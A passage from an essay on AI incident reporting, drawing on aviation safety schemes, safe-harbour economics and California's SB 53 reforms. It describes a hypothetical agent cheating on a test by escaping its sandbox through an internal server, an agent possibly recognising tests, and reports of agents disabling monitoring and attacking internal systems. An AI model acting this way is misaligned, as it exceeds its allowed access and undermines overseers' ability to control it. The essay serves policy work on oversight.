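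NASA publishes what it learns from the reports, without names. The FAA waives any fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reports a violation within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and the pilot has not been found in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. It removes only the penalty, so the FAA can still record that a violation took place.

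NASA's system works partly because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report makes it hard to tell who wrote it. With half a dozen frontier developers, removing the company's name hides very little, especially from competitors. The scheme would therefore suit engineers better than companies. Several thousand people work at these developers, and an engineer who had misconfigured a test environment could report it without being identified, even if readers guessed where she worked. The reports would have to go to a body that does not punish developers, which rules out an attorney general. Wei and Heim treat the choice between a regulator and another agency as one of the main decisions in designing a reporting system.

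Engineers would still need protection from their employers. SB 53 forbids retaliation, but only for disclosures to certain recipients about catastrophic danger or violations of the law. It might not protect an engineer who reported a near miss that involved neither.

After an accident, a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates. It can issue subpoenas, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. It establishes the probable cause and makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond to them within 90 days. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, so victims who sue an airline can use the underlying facts but have to prove the case themselves.

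The small number of AI developers is less of an obstacle here. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and the manufacturer of a crashed aircraft is publicly known. Severe liability isn't a decisive objection either, since airlines and manufacturers also face very large claims after a crash.

But investigators of AI incidents would depend heavily on the company under investigation, because nobody else understands its systems as well. The NTSB has the same problem. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts but keeps their lawyers and insurers out, and it writes the conclusions itself. An AI board could do the same and also invite the victim's engineers. In the July incident, investigators could have checked OpenAI's records against Hugging Face's.

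A plane crash is hard to miss, but an AI incident may remain secret unless someone reports it. An investigation board would therefore need incident reporting to be mandatory. It would also need a rule for choosing which incidents to investigate, since a few dozen investigators could study perhaps several serious ones a year.

### When to protect a company that reports

GovAI's most contentious proposal is the safe harbour for developers, which would give a company some protection in return for reporting its own failures. Outside researchers want a different safe harbour, one that protects them from developers.

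A worked example shows why it might be necessary. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, discovers that a fault in its product has harmed some customers, who don't know the cause. If they found out, Larkfield would expect to pay $20 million in damages. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the facts will emerge without its help, in which case it would also pay California's maximum penalty of $1 million for not reporting. On average, silence costs

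0.2 × ($20 million + $1 million) = $4.2 million

If a report would certainly lead to the lawsuits, reporting costs $20 million, so an unscrupulous company stays silent. Now suppose that officials must keep the report confidential and nobody can use it in court. The customers then have the same 20% chance of discovering the facts as before, and reporting costs

0.2 × $20 million = $4 million

Reporting now costs Larkfield slightly less than staying silent, and a larger penalty would widen the difference. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours in regulation and, for a voluntary scheme, something like a bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. If Larkfield stood to lose a $50 million bond as well, staying silent would cost it $14.2 million on average.

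But the arithmetic also shows the objection to safe harbours. Reporting became cheap because the injured customers still had an 80% chance of never learning what had happened to them. If officials told them, as they probably should, Larkfield would again have to pay $20 million. A safe harbour strong enough to get companies to disclose harm they have caused may therefore work by keeping the victims uninformed.

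This objection is much weaker for near misses, because there are no victims to deprive of a claim. A company that reports one mainly fears fines, bad publicity and the use of its report in a later lawsuit. Lawmakers could promise not to fine it for an honest mistake and bar the report from use as evidence, while leaving other evidence available. It would make sense to start any pilot with near misses.

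Even then, the protection could shelter a negligent company. If Larkfield reports the same escape four times, it has been candid but has failed to fix a known fault. Under conditions like the FAA's, protection would not cover deliberate violations or false reports, and it would lapse if the company did not make the repair it had promised. Cruise would not have deserved protection under such a rule, because its crash report omitted that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Officials should also keep the power to order a fix when they waive a fine.

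SB 53 offers reporting companies confidentiality but no such immunity. In Illinois, reports go straight to the attorney general, so a company may well have a lawyer write them, and the engineers who investigate later would then learn less from them.

### From a near miss to a test and an audit

Suppose lawmakers had adopted GovAI's recommendations and an agent at Larkfield then partly escaped a test environment. The environment had no direct internet access, but agents could download approved software through an internal server. While looking for the answers to its test, the agent found that the server would also forward other requests. A second barrier blocked the connection, and an alarm went off.

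Larkfield sends officials a one-page report within three days. Nobody is in danger, so the officials investigate a case of stolen weights first, but they tell Larkfield that day to keep the logs. An investigator later reads the logs with two of Larkfield's engineers. They find that the server had been set up this way for eleven months and that agents had tried the same trick 60 times. Nobody had noticed because only the second barrier had an alarm.

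Officials describe the fault to the other developers without naming Larkfield. Two of them find the same fault in their own servers. The developers may guess that Larkfield sent the warning, but they now have a reason to send warnings of their own.

A government testing institute bases an adversarial test on the near miss. It builds a harmless copy of the environment, gives Larkfield's model a task it can't complete honestly and counts how often the model tries to get out through the server. The model does so in 14 of 200 runs, or 7%. Larkfield repairs the server and trains the model further. In a second round of 200 runs, the model makes no attempt. If those runs were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the model's true rate of attempts in this test. But the model may have learned to recognise the test, so the institute should vary the setting before relying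 on that figure.

Larkfield's yearly audit comes four months later. The auditor checks every test environment against the repair plan rather than assessing whether the model is safe in general. Eleven of the twelve environments have the corrected server. An engineer built the twelfth from an old template after the repair, so it has the original fault. Larkfield corrects the template, and officials close the case.

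Each instrument provided something that the others could not. Testers had not thought of the server until the near miss revealed it. The report described one escape attempt, but only repeated tests could show how often the model would try again. The tests used a copy of the environment, so they could not have found the faulty template.

Under current law, most of this would depend on Larkfield's goodwill. The three states would probably not require a report. An auditor in Illinois would check the repair only if Larkfield's published framework covered it.

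### How evidence has changed the rules so far

SB 53 is partly a product of evidence. In July 2025, about three weeks after the governor's expert group delivered its report, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded it to include public disclosures by the largest developers. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the group's recommendations for the new provisions.

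The breach of Hugging Face a year later put more pressure on lawmakers than any report had. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, and to strengthen security throughout development.

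There is limited reason to suspect that a large company making such a request wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. Monitoring could be a heavier burden for a newcomer than for OpenAI, which has to rebuild its own safeguards anyway, but few small companies can afford to train a model large enough for the law to cover.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident gives more reason for suspicion. Constantin reports that it covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face breach, which was already public. The definition would exclude an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, attacked OpenAI's internal systems or made mistakes on a public website, and OpenAI's agents have reportedly done the first two. A law with this wording would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach but could miss other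 kinds of failure.

The proposed duty to monitor is more valuable, whatever OpenAI's motives, because companies could no longer avoid reports by looking less carefully.

In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On September 18 he issued an executive order asking experts for further changes within two months. One was to redefine critical safety incidents to include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

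The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them, the state would:

- set minimum safety standards for AI companies
- require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and use
- expand incident reporting
- have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
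- have the power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors

The power to order a shutdown would fill the largest gap in California's present system, where officials can read about a dangerous model but can't stop it without going to court. Officials would also have to judge an incident correctly within hours, possibly from a report by the company that caused it. A false alarm could cut off millions of users, so they would need expert staff and access to logs.

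None of these recommendations is law yet. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions from supporters, some of whom had reservations about the details. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the proposals on incident reporting were very close to what he would have recommended, but warned that much would depend on the wording of the legislation. He also noted that the recommendations leave the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent verifiers.

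AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers rather than wait for the regular legislative session. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the Legislature from January on "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers. Until they pass new legislation, California's reporting law would not cover a repeat of the July breach.
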